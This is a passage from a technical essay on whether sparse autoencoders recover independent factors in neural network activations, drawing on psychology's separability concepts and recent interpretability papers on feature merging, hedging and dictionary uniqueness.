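A readout with weights (1, 1, −1, −1) gives 1 for every red picture and −1 for every blue one, even though no neuron represents colour on its own. But the weights (1, −1, −1, 1) pick out "red triangles and blue squares" just as well, and hardly anyone would think of that as a single property.

The difference appears when a researcher tests the readout on a new shape. If the researcher fits it on triangles alone, the natural weights are (1, 0, −1, 0), which give zero for both red and blue squares, so the readout can't distinguish them. If the layer instead had one neuron for colour and another for shape, a readout fitted on triangles would work perfectly on squares.

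Bernardi et al. (2020), in *The Geometry of Abstraction in the Hippocampus and Prefrontal Cortex*, call this kind of accuracy cross-condition generalization performance. A related measure, the parallelism score, reflects whether changing one factor moves the activation in the same direction whatever the other factors are. *Task structure and nonlinearity jointly determine learned representational geometry* (2024) applies it to artificial networks. In the layer with four neurons, changing blue to red moves the activation along (1, 0, −1, 0) for triangles and (0, 1, 0, −1) for squares. These directions are at right angles, so the score is 0. It would be 1 if colour and shape had separate neurons.

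Brains can acquire this kind of generalization through learning. *Learning shapes neural geometry in the primate prefrontal cortex* describes animals learning a task in which colours signalled one of two contexts. Early in learning, neurons that distinguished the contexts with blue and green tended not to do so with pink and khaki. By the end, a decoder trained to distinguish the contexts with blue and green also worked with pink and khaki.

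In language models, ordinary decoding can be considerably more accurate than generalization to conditions left out of the decoder's training. Zeng and Wang (2026), in *Abstract representational geometry supports inference in large language models*, gave models a task with four nonsense words, each of which required the answer "left" or "right". From time to time, all the correct answers reversed without warning. Averaged over layers, a decoder identified which set of answers was in force with 75 percent accuracy, but with only 59 percent accuracy on left-out conditions, where chance is 50 percent. Fine-tuning the models on similar tasks raised these figures to 87 and 67 percent. The decoders used the models' activations, not SAE features.

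### Encoding separability and decoding separability

A colour readout can work on a new shape even if the network doesn't represent colour separately from shape. *Linking signal detection theory and encoding models to reveal independent neural representations* (Soto, Vucovich and Ashby, 2018) explains why. It extends general recognition theory to the brain by distinguishing how neurons encode a dimension from what a decoder can recover.

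Let r be the list of responses from the channels that encode colour, where a channel can be a neuron or a group of similar neurons. Encoding separability holds if

p(r | red triangle) = p(r | red square)

and the same is true for blue. A decoder turns r into a single estimate of colour, ĉ. Decoding separability holds if

p(ĉ | red triangle) = p(ĉ | red square)

and the same is true for blue. If encoding separability holds, so does decoding separability, because the same decoder is working on the same distribution of responses. The converse is false. Suppose two channels have the following average responses, with the same amount of noise for every picture.

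| Picture | Channel 1 | Channel 2 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red triangle | 3 | 1 | 4 |
| Red square | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| Blue triangle | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Blue square | 0 | 1 | 1 |

Both channels respond differently to triangles and squares of the same colour, so encoding separability fails. But a decoder that adds the channels gives 4 for red and 1 for blue, whatever the shape. In general, if δ is the difference between the average responses to a red triangle and a red square, any decoder whose weights b satisfy b · δ = 0 gives the same average output for both. Here δ is (2, −2) and b is (1, 1), so b · δ = 0.

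A failure of decoding separability therefore proves that encoding separability fails too, but a success doesn't show that encoding separability holds. Soto and colleagues argue that neuroscientists have often mistakenly inferred independence from a success. For example, researchers train a classifier to recognize people from brain activity while participants view faces with one expression, then test it on another expression. If accuracy is above chance, they conclude that the brain represents identity independently of expression. A classifier whose accuracy fell from 95 to 60 percent could pass this test, though the drop is evidence against independence. Soto and Narasiwodeyar (2023), in *Improving the validity of neuroimaging decoding tests*, add that brain imaging makes false positives more likely because it measures neural activity only indirectly.

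Finding that the directions for two factors are nearly perpendicular is also poor evidence that they are independent. Researchers sometimes infer from this that the brain represents the factors independently, but Soto and colleagues reply that two random directions in a high-dimensional space would usually be nearly perpendicular too.

Network activations don't have the measurement problem, but it is less obvious which of them should count as the channels for colour. If r is the whole layer, any information about shape in that layer makes encoding separability fail. A dictionary is more useful, since researchers can treat the features labelled as colours as the channels and check whether their activations change with shape.

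However, a feature is a kind of decoder, because the SAE's encoder computes its activation from the layer. A feature that added the two channels in the table would respond identically to red triangles and red squares, even though neither channel does. So a "red" feature that responds to red regardless of shape doesn't show that the network itself keeps colour and shape apart. Researchers also need to test what changing the feature does.

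### Changing one factor at a time

A feature can track colour accurately without giving independent control of it. Increasing the feature's activation might change the model's answers about shape, or have no effect.

*From Isolation to Entanglement* (Mueller, Lee and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes several ways steering can separate two concepts. A feature is selective if steering it affects its own concept much more than others. A concept is independent if its own feature affects it much more than other features do. Two features are disjoint if the effect of steering both equals the sum of the effects of steering each alone.

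Suppose steering "red" raises a model's score for red by 3 and its score for triangle by 1, while steering "triangle" raises triangle by 3 and red by 1. If steering both raises each score by 4, the effects add up exactly and the features are disjoint. But each feature also changes the other concept's score, so neither is perfectly selective. Mueller and colleagues found a similar pattern in real SAEs, where features with almost no interaction often affected several concepts.

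### Tests for a dictionary

The definitions above suggest three main tests for whether a dictionary separates colour from shape. This set of tests is constructed from the psychology and is not an established benchmark. No published study appears to have run all of it on SAE features. Mueller and colleagues come closest, having labelled sentences for voice, tense, sentiment and domain, controlled how strongly two of the concepts were correlated in the training data, and measured both what features responded to and what steering them did.

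The pictures for such a test should include every combination of colour and shape equally often, even if the SAE's training data did not. Otherwise a feature for triangles could look like a feature for red because most triangles were red. Three or more shapes would be better than two, since a readout is less likely to work on several new shapes by chance.

**Activation.** The "red" feature should respond to red squares just as it does to red circles, and stay inactive on blue pictures of either shape. Comparing averages can miss a difference, because a feature that always has an activation of 2 on red circles but alternates equally between 0 and 4 on red squares averages 2 on both. Soto and colleagues compare whole distributions by measuring the area between their curves, which is 0 if the distributions are identical and 2 if they don't overlap. If several features represent red, researchers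 should compare their joint activations. Separability can hold in only one direction, so researchers should also test the shape features across colours.

**Readout.** A colour readout fitted to the SAE feature activations for squares should work on circles about as well as one fitted on circles, not just better than chance. Researchers should also run the same test on the layer's original activations. If the readout transfers with the original activations but not with the SAE features, the SAE has probably combined factors that the network kept separate. If it transfers with neither, combined features may be a fair description of the network.

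**Intervention.** Suppose a researcher shows a model a blue square, turns off the "blue" feature and sets "red" to a value typical of red squares. The model's answer about colour should change and its answer about shape should not. The same change should have the same effect on a blue circle. To test decisional separability, the researcher can hold "red" at a fixed value while varying the shape, and the model's judgement of colour should stay the same. Psychologists can't hold a person's perception of red fixed like this.

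A dictionary with one feature for each combination would give different results from one with separate features for colour and shape.

| Test | Separate features | Combined features |
|---|---|---|
| Compare a feature's activation on red squares and red circles | "Red" responds equally to both | "Red square" responds only to squares |
| Fit a colour readout on squares and try it on circles | Works | Performs at chance |
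| Replace the active colour feature on a blue circle | "Red" changes the colour only | "Red square" changes the colour and the shape |

The intervention has to include more than one shape, because replacing "blue square" with "red square" on a blue square would change only the colour. The combined feature would then seem to control colour independently of shape.

Perceptual independence is harder to adapt to networks. A person sees the same picture slightly differently each time, but a network normally produces the same activations for the same input. Researchers could instead use many red squares that differ in size and position, and check whether the activations of "red" and "square" rise and fall together. But a correlation would be hard to interpret, because larger squares might activate both features more strongly.

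Other parts of the psychology have no real counterpart in a network. A layer performs the same sequence of operations on red squares and red circles, so there is no delay to measure as Garner interference. A feature also has no voluntary attention, so researchers can't instruct it to ignore shape. They can tell a language model to attend only to colour, but that changes the activations the SAE receives, and the result depends on how well the model follows instructions. The lack of voluntary attention does remove one source of confusion. Soto, Zheng and colleagues note that people's attention may switch briefly to an irrelevant dimension just because it varies, which can slow them down even if the dimensions are perceptually separable.

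Tests on colour and shape alone can't establish that an SAE's features match human dimensions, because the SAE might separate brightness from saturation just as cleanly, and most people find those hard to separate. That result would be good evidence that the SAE recovers factors that vary in the inputs, but poor evidence of a match with people. Researchers would also need to test integral pairs, such as brightness and saturation, and look for weaker separation than between colour and shape.

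## How sparsity can merge independent factors

Even if a network keeps colour and shape apart, an SAE trained on it may merge them, because a combined feature such as "red triangle" gives a sparser description. Till (2024), in *Do sparse autoencoders find "true features"?*, gave an early version of this argument. Applied to colour and shape, its premises are:

1. The network represents "red" and "triangle" as separate directions, and a red triangle as their sum.
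2. Red triangles are fairly common in the training data.
3. One feature pointing along the sum can rebuild a red triangle as accurately as two features can.
4. The training loss depends only on reconstruction error and on how much the features activate.
5. The dictionary has room for the extra feature.

Adding a "red triangle" feature therefore lowers the loss, even if colour and shape are independent. In that case, if half of all pictures are red and half are triangles, a quarter are red triangles, which is plenty for a combined feature.

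### One activation instead of two

Suppose the direction for "red" is (1, 0) and the direction for "triangle" is (0, 1), so both have length 1 and they meet at right angles. A red triangle with both factors at strength 1 produces the activation (1, 1). The SAE can rebuild it in two ways:

separate: 1 × (1, 0) + 1 × (0, 1) = (1, 1), with L1 = 2 and L0 = 2

combined: √2 × (1/√2, 1/√2) = (1, 1), with L1 = √2 ≈ 1.41 and L0 = 1

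The combined direction also has length 1. Researchers usually fix the length of every direction, because training could otherwise reduce the penalty by making the directions longer and the activations smaller.

If red has strength a and triangle has strength b, the L1 penalty is a + b for separate features and √(a² + b²) for a combined feature. These are the city-block and Euclidean distances that psychologists use for separable and integral dimensions. Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026) prove in *C²R* that when reconstruction is equally good, both an L1 penalty and a top-k rule favour the merged direction. A top-k rule has no such penalty, but the combined feature frees one of the k places for something else in the picture.

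The combined feature saves nothing unless "red" and "triangle" stay off while it is on. An encoder can arrange this. If x and y are the two coordinates of the activation, it can compute

red = ReLU(x − y)

triangle = ReLU(y − x)

red triangle = ReLU(√2(x + y − 1))

Only the "red" feature is active for a red object that isn't a triangle, (1, 0), and only the "red triangle" feature is active for a red triangle, (1, 1). The "red" feature therefore has an exception for triangles, much like the exceptions researchers call feature absorption.

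### Six features or nine

Combined features reduce the number of features active on each picture but require a wider dictionary. With three colours and three shapes, a dictionary needs six separate features or nine combined ones. With 100 colours and 100 shapes, it needs 200 separate features or 10,000 combined ones, and if all the combinations are equally common, each combined feature is active on only one picture in 10,000.

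Dictionary width matters because a feature that represents a combination can't represent anything else. Till considered the objection that leaving out a third factor would increase the reconstruction error, and replied that this matters little if the factor is rare and the combination is common. A wider dictionary could represent both the third factor and the combination, but the extra features could also represent more combinations, including the same two factors in different proportions. Till suspected that this had already happened in language models. Bricken and colleagues had found hundreds of features for the word "the" in particular contexts, such as mathematical prose, and these could be combinations of a feature for "the" with features for topics.

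In *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025) use this tension between activations and width to discourage merging. They train nested dictionaries, in which the first few features must reconstruct the input on their own, then a larger set containing them must do the same, and so on. A small inner dictionary has too few features to represent every combination separately, so general features work better there. The resulting features point in less similar directions, which suggests less merging, though reconstruction is slightly worse.

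### A toy experiment and its axes

In *Sparse autoencoders find composed features in small toy models*, Anders, Neo and colleagues (2024) tested the argument on a network whose factors they had chosen. In effect, each input had one of two colours and one of two shapes, and all four combinations were equally common. The network had to compress these four factors into two hidden numbers and then recover them. It placed the two colours at opposite ends of one line and the two shapes at opposite ends of a perpendicular line. Anders and colleagues then trained SAEs on the hidden numbers.

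In the equal-strength dataset that Anders and colleagues built, each input's colour and shape had the same strength, drawn at random between 0 and 1. Only one of five SAEs trained with the same settings found even a single original factor. Anders and colleagues then varied the learning rate and the sparsity penalty by a factor of 100 each, and got mostly separate features at only one combination of settings. In their independent-strength dataset, where they drew the two strengths separately, the SAEs learned combined features even more consistently. When they changed the data so that 75 percent of inputs contained only a colour or only a shape, more SAEs found the original factors, but still not reliably.

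Commenters on the post objected to the choice of axes. An SAE receives only points on a plane, and it may be impossible to tell from those points which axes the experimenters used to generate them. In the equal-strength dataset, every point lies on a diagonal, halfway between a colour and a shape, so the diagonals are the natural axes. For inputs of strength A, the sparsity penalty is √2 × A with the diagonals and 2A with the original axes. Cheng and Pachella had raised a similar objection about integral dimensions, arguing that experimenters might have varied the wrong ones.

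Anders and colleagues had already called this dataset contrived and said the combinations were "probably a more natural basis" for it. In the comments, Anders agreed that other axes could have generated the same data, but still considered the result a failure because researchers use SAEs to find the factors a model really has.

The independent-strength dataset looks like a fairer test, since its points fill a whole square. But an L1 penalty favours the diagonals there too. With separate features, an input with strengths a and b costs a + b, which averages 1. With combined features, a red triangle that is more red than triangular needs "red triangle" plus a little "red square", because the square partly cancels the triangle. The cost is

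(a + b)/√2 + |a − b|/√2 = √2 × max(a, b)

The larger of two random numbers between 0 and 1 averages 2/3, so the average sparsity penalty is about 0.94. Combined features have a lower penalty whenever the weaker strength is more than about 41 percent of the stronger one, as it is for about 59 percent of inputs.

Almost every input in this dataset needs two active features with either set of axes, so merging lowers L1 without lowering L0. A top-k rule that allowed two active features would not favor the diagonals. If it allowed only one, it would favor them, as L1 does, because their average squared error would be 1/12, compared with 1/6 for the other set of axes.

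When 75 percent of inputs contain a single factor, the average sparsity penalty is instead lower for separate features. If single factors have the same range of strengths, it is about 0.63 for separate features and about 0.77 for combined ones. The sparsity penalty therefore can't explain why some SAEs still learned combined features. They may have got stuck in a poor solution during training. Till raised this possibility in the comments about the equal-strength dataset, where many of the SAEs had not reached the lowest possible loss.

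Two colours and two shapes are also an unusually easy case for merging, because there are four factors and four combinations, so an SAE can learn one feature per combination without extra width. Anders and colleagues expected SAEs to recover the separate factors when there were many values of each. One commenter pointed out that Sharkey and colleagues had already recovered the original factors in a similar experiment with many more factors and dimensions.

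### Larger dictionaries in real models

In a real language model, nobody knows the factors in advance. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann and colleagues, 2025) instead compares SAEs of different widths trained on the same layer. It uses eight SAEs for GPT-2 Small, with 768 to 98,304 features, and two for Gemma 2 2B.

Stitching moves features from a larger SAE into a smaller one. If adding a feature improves reconstruction, it carries information that the smaller SAE lacked. If adding it makes reconstruction worse, the smaller SAE probably represented that information already, and now represents it twice. Bussmann and Leask, who described an earlier version of this work, found that the cosine similarity between feature directions mostly predicts which will happen. Cosine similarity is 1 if two directions are the same and 0 if they are at right angles.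 They compared an SAE with 1,536 features to one with 768. Of the 657 features whose similarity to every feature in the smaller SAE was 0.7 or less, 628 improved reconstruction. Of the other 879, 598 made it worse. Replacing features in the smaller SAE with their close relatives from the larger one almost always lowered L0.

If larger SAEs only divided broad features into narrower ones, each narrower feature would resemble only one feature in the smaller SAE. Leask and colleagues found that some features in larger SAEs resembled several, as a "blue square" feature would resemble both "blue" and "square". Their similarity threshold is barely low enough to detect a mixture of two features. An equal mixture of two directions at right angles has a cosine similarity of 0.71 to each, but an equal mixture of three has a similarity of only 0.58 and would count as a new feature. Their method, stitching,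 may therefore miss many of the more complex combinations.

Leask and colleagues looked for combinations more directly by training a second SAE, a meta-SAE, on the feature directions of the SAE with 49,152 features. The meta-SAE rebuilt each direction from about four of only 2,304 meta-features. A feature for Albert Einstein broke down into meta-features for scientists, famous people, astronomy, German, electricity and words starting with a capital E. A feature for the Android operating system broke down into mobile phones, operating systems and Californian cities.

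The meta-SAE explained 55 percent of the variance in the directions. To check the meta-features' meanings, Leask and colleagues gave a language model the labels of a feature's meta-features and asked it to pick the feature's own label from five options. It was right for 73 percent of 1,000 features, compared with 20 percent for guessing. The meta-features also resembled the features of an ordinary SAE of about the same size. When Leask and colleagues replaced the meta-features with their nearest equivalents from an ordinary SAE and retrained the encoder, reconstruction became only slightly worse.

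This is good evidence that many features in large dictionaries share parts that are often meaningful, but weaker evidence that SAEs merge factors the model keeps independent. Einstein is more than a famous German scientist, and a model that stores facts about him might well have a separate direction for him. The 45 percent of variance that the meta-SAE left unexplained could include such directions. Running the readout test described earlier on both the original activations and the features would test for merging more directly.

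If merging is partly a product of the training rule, changing the rule should reduce it. Levinson (2026), in *MetaSAEs*, trained a meta-SAE alongside the main SAE and penalized any feature that the meta-SAE could rebuild easily. In GPT-2 Large, this reduced the average correlation between features' firing by 7.5 percent and raised the average fuzzing score of their labels from 0.230 to 0.248, but increased reconstruction error by 9.3 percent. These gains are small, and only 51.6 percent of the matched features improved their scores. The strongest penalty made the features more correlated.

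Levinson's examples are also a different kind of mixture from a "red triangle" feature, which is active only when both factors are present. The ordinary SAE had one feature for the word "too" that was active for either meaning, as in "too hot" or "me too", and the modified SAE had a separate feature for each.

### Too few active features

Researchers usually choose L0 by balancing sparsity against accurate reconstruction. *Sparse but Wrong* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2025) argues that L0 has a correct value, and that an SAE with too few active features mixes factors together.

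Chanin and Garriga-Alonso generated activations from five factors at right angles to one another. Each was present 40 percent of the time, so an average input contained two. The first factor tended to occur with each of the other four, which were otherwise uncorrelated. An SAE with an L0 of 2 recovered all five. They then started another SAE from this correct solution but limited its L0 to 1.8. During training, the features for the other four factors each took on some of the first factor but none of one another. When the correlations were made negative, each of these features took on a negative amount of the first factor. They suggest that in a language model, a feature for French poetry could contain a small negative component for Harry Potter, because the two rarely appear together.

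In a larger test with 50 factors, inputs contained 11 factors on average. When Chanin and Garriga-Alonso allowed only five active features, the trained SAE had a reconstruction error of 2.73, while a dictionary with the 50 correct directions had an error of 4.88. A researcher who chose between them by reconstruction at equal sparsity would therefore reject the correct dictionary. Too low a limit on active features distorted every feature, but many remained intact when the limit was too high, at 18.

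Chanin and Garriga-Alonso tested SAEs on real models by measuring how well a few SAE features could classify text on more than 100 tasks. SAEs for Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B did best with an L0 of around 200, but many publicly available SAEs have an L0 below 100. The GPT-2 SAEs that Leask and colleagues stitched together have an L0 between 35 and 44, although the best L0 for GPT-2 may differ.

### Too narrow a dictionary

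A dictionary can also mix factors because it has too few features in total. In *Feature Hedging*, Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso (2025) call this hedging and attribute it to the reconstruction error rather than the sparsity penalty.

Suppose 40 percent of pictures are red, a quarter of the red ones are striped, and nothing else is striped. An SAE with a single feature could point it exactly along "red", but its reconstructions would omit the stripes in 10 percent of pictures, for an average squared error of 0.10. If the direction turns about 17 degrees towards "striped", the error on plain red pictures rises from 0 to 0.08, but the error on striped ones falls from 1 to 0.45. The average falls to about 0.07. Squaring gives large errors more weight, so the improvement on the few striped pictures outweighs the small error added to the more numerous plain red ones.

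Chanin and colleagues trained SAEs with one feature on pairs of factors like these. When one factor occurred only with the other, the feature mixed them, and a stronger sparsity penalty didn't prevent this. When the factors were merely more likely to occur together, a strong penalty prevented the mixing. When the factors were independent, the feature represented one of them correctly, but the other leaked into the decoder's bias, which the SAE adds to every reconstruction.

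To measure hedging in language models, Chanin and colleagues added 64 features to a trained SAE, trained it further, and checked whether the old features had shifted along the new directions. In one example, they added a single feature, which came to represent CSS style sheets in web pages. The old feature that shifted most along the new feature's direction was for "rel", an HTML attribute that often appears in links to style sheets. For Gemma 2 2B, hedging was much worse in dictionaries with 4,096 features or fewer, but still present at 65,536. Nested dictionaries are more prone to it because their inner levels are narrow.

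Hedging and the original argument therefore predict different mistakes.

| | Combined feature | Hedging |
|---|---|---|
| Example | "Red triangle" gets its own feature | "Red" contains a little "striped" |
| Dictionary | Has room to spare | Is too narrow |
| Main cause | Sparsity penalty or limit | Squared reconstruction error |
| Can happen with independent factors | Yes, if they often occur together | No, except in the decoder's bias |

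Widening a dictionary reduces hedging but makes room for combined features, so no width is safe from both.

### When merging lowers the loss

The number of colours and shapes matters most when all combinations are equally common. Replacing separate features with combined ones saves about 0.59λ per picture, where λ is the weight of the L1 penalty, however many colours and shapes there are. But the number of extra features needed grows quickly as that number rises.

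| Colours and shapes | Separate features | Combined features | Saving per extra feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 and 2 | 4 | 4 | No extra features needed |
| 3 and 3 | 6 | 9 | 0.20λ |
| 10 and 10 | 20 | 100 | 0.007λ |
| 100 and 100 | 200 | 10,000 | 0.00006λ |

Some combinations of factors are more common than others, and an SAE can merge the frequent ones while leaving the rest separate. Suppose it has one spare feature, which could represent either a combination that occurs in a fraction p of inputs or a missing factor that occurs in a fraction q. If all strengths are 1 and the missing factor is at right angles to the rest, representing the combination lowers the loss by 0.59λp, and representing the missing factor lowers it by (1 − λ)q. When λ is 0.32, the combination lowers the loss more if it is more than about 3.6 times as common as the missing factor. When λ is 0.1, it has to be about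 15 times as common. Tighter sparsity (a larger λ) therefore makes more combinations worth merging.

An SAE trained on photographs of streets might have separate features for most colours and shapes but a combined one for "red octagon", because stop signs are common. People can attend to a stop sign's colour separately from its shape as easily as they can for any other object, but this ability has no effect on the SAE's training loss.

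## Whether sparsity singles out one correct dictionary

Several dictionaries might describe the same activations equally well. If so, none of them would be the correct one, and "combined feature" would only describe how people prefer to divide things. The argument about merging depends on the assumption that a network is built from parts such as "red" and "triangle", which an SAE may or may not find. The strongest case for SAEs is that sparsity rules out all but one dictionary.

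### Why independence isn't enough

Locatello and colleagues (2018) proved in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* that no method is guaranteed to recover statistically independent factors from unlabelled data without further assumptions about both the method and the data.

Suppose redness x and pointedness y are independent, and each follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. Define

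u = (x + y)/√2

v = (x − y)/√2

Then u and v are also independent, with the same normal distributions as x and y. One program could draw pictures from x and y, and another could draw the same pictures from u and v. Nothing in the pictures would show which program had drawn them, so a method that recovered x and y would be right about the first program and wrong about the second.

The rotation works here because a normal distribution in two dimensions is a round cloud, which looks the same from every angle. We can also adapt it to other continuous factors, even if their distribution has corners that reveal the axes. We can stretch each axis until its distribution is normal, rotate the cloud, and undo the stretching. This gives a new pair of independent factors with the original distribution. Commenters on the toy experiment with two colours and two shapes similarly complained that the points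 didn't show which axes had generated them.

The theorem covers arbitrary data, but *A Commentary on the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020) points out that real data may have structure that favours the true factors, and sparsity could be such a structure.

### What sparsity adds

SAEs assume that activations are weighted sums of directions, but this assumption alone doesn't identify the directions either. Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Probing, Start Coding*, give the reason. If the columns of W are the directions and z lists their strengths, then for any invertible matrix M,

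Wz = (WM)(M⁻¹z)

so WM is another dictionary that rebuilds every activation exactly. Most choices of M make the description less sparse, however. Suppose 10 percent of pictures contain something red, 10 percent contain a triangle, and the two are independent. With separate axes for red and triangle, the average number of active factors is 0.2. With the diagonal axes u and v, almost any picture that contains either factor needs both axes, so the average is 0.38. The correct axes are also visible in the data, because pictures with only one of the factors fall along two lines. Sparse factors are outside the scope of Locatello's theorem, which requires a continuous distribution, while a sparse factor is exactly zero most of the time.

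Even with a known dictionary, two sparse descriptions might produce the same activation. If each uses at most k directions, the difference between them uses at most 2k. Descriptions are therefore unique if no combination of up to 2k directions cancels out. The earlier example with two neurons fails this condition because "red" and "blue" pointed in opposite directions, so equal amounts of both cancel out.

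Layers with thousands of neurons have more room. Barin-Pacela and colleagues calculate that if 100 of a million factors are active at once, a non-linear method can recover the active ones from about 920 neurons, while a linear readout would need about 20,000. These figures assume the dictionary is known, but an SAE has to learn it.

### A theory of atomic features

Peng and colleagues set out conditions under which the dictionary itself is unique. They start from a postulate, a precise version of the linear representation hypothesis, that every input x has an activation

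f(x) = Az(x)

where A has M columns, each a direction of length 1, and z(x) has at most K entries above zero and none below. They call these features atoms. The directions must also satisfy

‖Av‖ ≥ γ‖v‖

for some fixed γ above zero and every v with up to 2K non-zero entries. This is a stronger version of the condition that no 2K directions cancel out.

Their uniqueness theorem compares the dictionary with any other that meets the same condition and rebuilds every activation exactly. For example, with 1,000 atoms and at most 10 active at once, it gives the following results.

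| Other dictionary | Result |
|---|---|
| 1,000 features, at most 10 active | Must consist of the same atoms |
| Any number of features, at most 9 active | Impossible |
| 999 features or fewer, at most 19 active | Impossible |
| 999 features or fewer, 20 or more active | Not ruled out |
| More than 1,000 features, at most 10 active | Not ruled out |

So leaving out even one feature means that some input needs at least twice as many active features as before.

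The theorem also requires that, for every set of K atoms, some inputs use only those atoms, with strengths that vary so freely that no finite number of lower-dimensional slices contains all of those inputs. This condition excludes the argument for merging, because in that argument red and triangle both had strength 1. If some triangles are strongly red and others faintly red, their activations fill part of a plane, which no finite set of directions can cover if they are used one at a time.

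Peng and colleagues illustrate the result with a person with a very small vocabulary who sees a tree beside a sidewalk every day. The word "sidewalktree" would save space in the vocabulary and shorten most descriptions. But to describe a tree in a field, the person would need another word, such as "nosidewalk", and have to say "nosidewalk sidewalktree". Separate words for "tree" and "sidewalk" would take no more space and would describe the tree in one word.

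This pressure depends on how often the parts occur separately. If almost every octagon is a stop sign, there is little pressure against a "red octagon" feature. The theorem also limits the maximum number of active features on any input, while SAE training usually rewards a lower average or a smaller error. A wider dictionary could keep "red" and "octagon" and add "red octagon" for stop signs, which would lower the average without lowering the maximum. The theorem excludes that dictionary because "red" and "octagon" together can cancel "red octagon", but SAE training does not exclude it.

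### Atoms in a dictionary that is too small

Nobody knows how many atoms a language model has, and any real SAE is probably too narrow to contain them all. Peng and colleagues therefore prove a second result, the recovery principle, for dictionaries that are too small and only approximately correct. It guarantees that a dictionary of width m recovers atom i if

pᵢ ≥ C × T(m)

where pᵢ is the fraction of inputs on which the atom is active, T(m) is the sum of these fractions for all atoms after the m most common, and C is a constant. As the dictionary gets wider, T(m) falls and the guarantee covers more atoms, starting with the most common.

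The guarantee is weak. Suppose the frequency of the i-th most common atom is proportional to 1/i². Even if C were only 1, the proof would guarantee only that a dictionary with 4,096 features contains the 64 most common atoms, and that one with 131,072 features contains about the 360 most common. In simulations, Peng and colleagues recovered a much larger share, so dictionaries probably recover more atoms than the proof guarantees.

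The proof also assumes that exactly K atoms are active on every input, that the dictionary has the right K, and that its reconstruction error is within a constant factor of the lowest possible. It further requires that no atom always accompanies another. If octagons and red things occurred only together, no method could separate them. If octagons were always red but other things were sometimes red too, a version of the theorem modified for hierarchies would apply.

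### Stability across width and training data

If the recovery principle holds, features of a narrow SAE should reappear in wider ones. Peng and colleagues tested this on two embedding models, Gemini and Nemotron, which turn a whole text into one vector for uses such as search. They trained SAEs with 512 to 131,072 features on vectors for about 90 million texts, and counted two features as a match if the cosine similarity of their directions was at least 0.7. A feature was persistent if it had a match in every wider SAE.

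| Width | Persistent, Gemini | Persistent, Nemotron | Matched after retraining with another random seed, Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 59.2% | 50.6% | 91.8% |
| 4,096 | 72.6% | 69.4% | 87.0% |
| 32,768 | 48.5% | 38.9% | 54.5% |

These matches can't be due to chance, because random directions would be nearly perpendicular. But 0.7 is a loose threshold for this purpose. An equal mixture of two perpendicular directions just passes it when compared with either one, so "red" in one SAE could match "red triangle" in another.

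Peng and colleagues also matched features by the correlation between their activations, which catches such cases better. If half of all pictures are red and half of those are triangles, the on-off patterns of "red" and "red triangle" have a correlation of only 0.58, below the matching threshold of 0.7. At that threshold, 59.7 percent of the Gemini features and 66.4 percent of the Nemotron features at width 4,096 were persistent, so most of the persistence is probably real.

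The number of active features also affects persistence. The SAEs with 4,096 features allowed 32 active features per text, while the widest ones allowed 128. When Peng and colleagues retrained the narrower SAEs to allow 128 active features, persistence fell to 58.7 percent for Gemini and 63.6 percent for Nemotron.

A second prediction is that SAEs trained on different sets of texts will share the atoms that are common in both sets. For each embedding model, Peng and colleagues trained SAEs with 16,384 features on five sets: the full collection, the datasets built from Wikipedia, the datasets not built from it, and two random groups of datasets. Between 26 and 59 percent of feature directions matched across pairs of sets. For comparison, they used principal component analysis, which finds perpendicular directions in order of how much the data vary along them. At most 15 percent of its directions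 matched, and the median was 1 percent.

This comparison makes it unlikely that the SAEs agreed only because the texts were similar. But principal components are an easy baseline to beat, since small changes in the data can rotate components with similar variance. Agreement between the two embedding models is more striking, because they have different vector spaces. About 11,000 of the 131,072 features in each model's widest SAE had a counterpart in the other model's SAE with an activation correlation of at least 0.7. These included features for mechanical bearings, trade tariffs and comments in source code.

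Peng and colleagues suggest testing the theory next on a language model's internal layers. An embedding model has to summarize a text, so topics such as trade tariffs should be prominent in its vectors. A layer that helps predict the next word must also represent grammar, position in a list and other temporary details, which may not divide as neatly into separate features.

Neither test distinguishes atoms from common combinations. Peng and colleagues checked which features of an SAE persist in a wider one. In the widest SAEs they checked this way, more common features were much more likely to persist, as the recovery principle predicts. But a combination such as "red octagon" is also more useful in an SAE when it is more common, so common combinations could persist for the same reason.

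### Different seeds, different features

Training starts from random numbers determined by a seed. If there is one correct dictionary and training finds it, the seed shouldn't matter. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained two SAEs from different seeds, each with 32,768 features, on the same layer of the small language model Pythia 160M, using the same data in the same order. Only 42 percent of the features matched. With 131,072 features on a layer of Llama 3 8B, 30 percent did. Both the encoder and the decoder directions had to match, which is a stricter criterion than the direction test of Peng and colleagues.

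Some of the unmatched features were interpretable. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its label scored 0.865 on the detection test, though its closest counterpart in the other SAE was largely unrelated. When Paulo and Belrose trained nine SAEs, about 35 percent of an average SAE's features still appeared in none of the other eight. They concluded that an SAE usefully divides up the activations rather than giving a complete list of the features a model uses.

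Peng and colleagues can explain much of this disagreement. If an SAE has room for only some of the rarer atoms, SAEs trained from different seeds may learn different ones. In their own retraining experiment, the share of matched features fell as SAEs got wider, but the number rose from 470 at width 512 to 17,856 at width 32,768. Paulo and Belrose found that longer training increased the overlap, which suggests some of the disagreement comes from unfinished training. They attribute the rest to the many local optima of the training loss, which are solutions that small adjustments can't improve. Even if a theorem shows that the best dictionary is unique, training may not reach it.

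Agreement across seeds also depends on the training rule. SAEs with an L1 penalty agreed more than top-k SAEs, even at similar levels of sparsity. But an L1 penalty can also favour combined features, as the diagonal axes showed, so more agreement needn't mean more accurate features.

In *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders*, Lim, Dasari and colleagues (2026) studied which features reappear. They trained top-k SAEs with 8,192 features and three seeds on a 512-dimensional layer of Pythia 70M. The last column below gives an estimate of how many dimensions non-linear decoding needs, based on the earlier formula, k log(m/k). Here m is the SAE's width, because the true number of factors is unknown.

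| Active features (k) | Features found with all three seeds | Dimensions needed |
|---|---|---|
| 64 | 64.2% | 311 |
| 128 | 55.7% | 532 |
| 256 | 3.4% | 887 |

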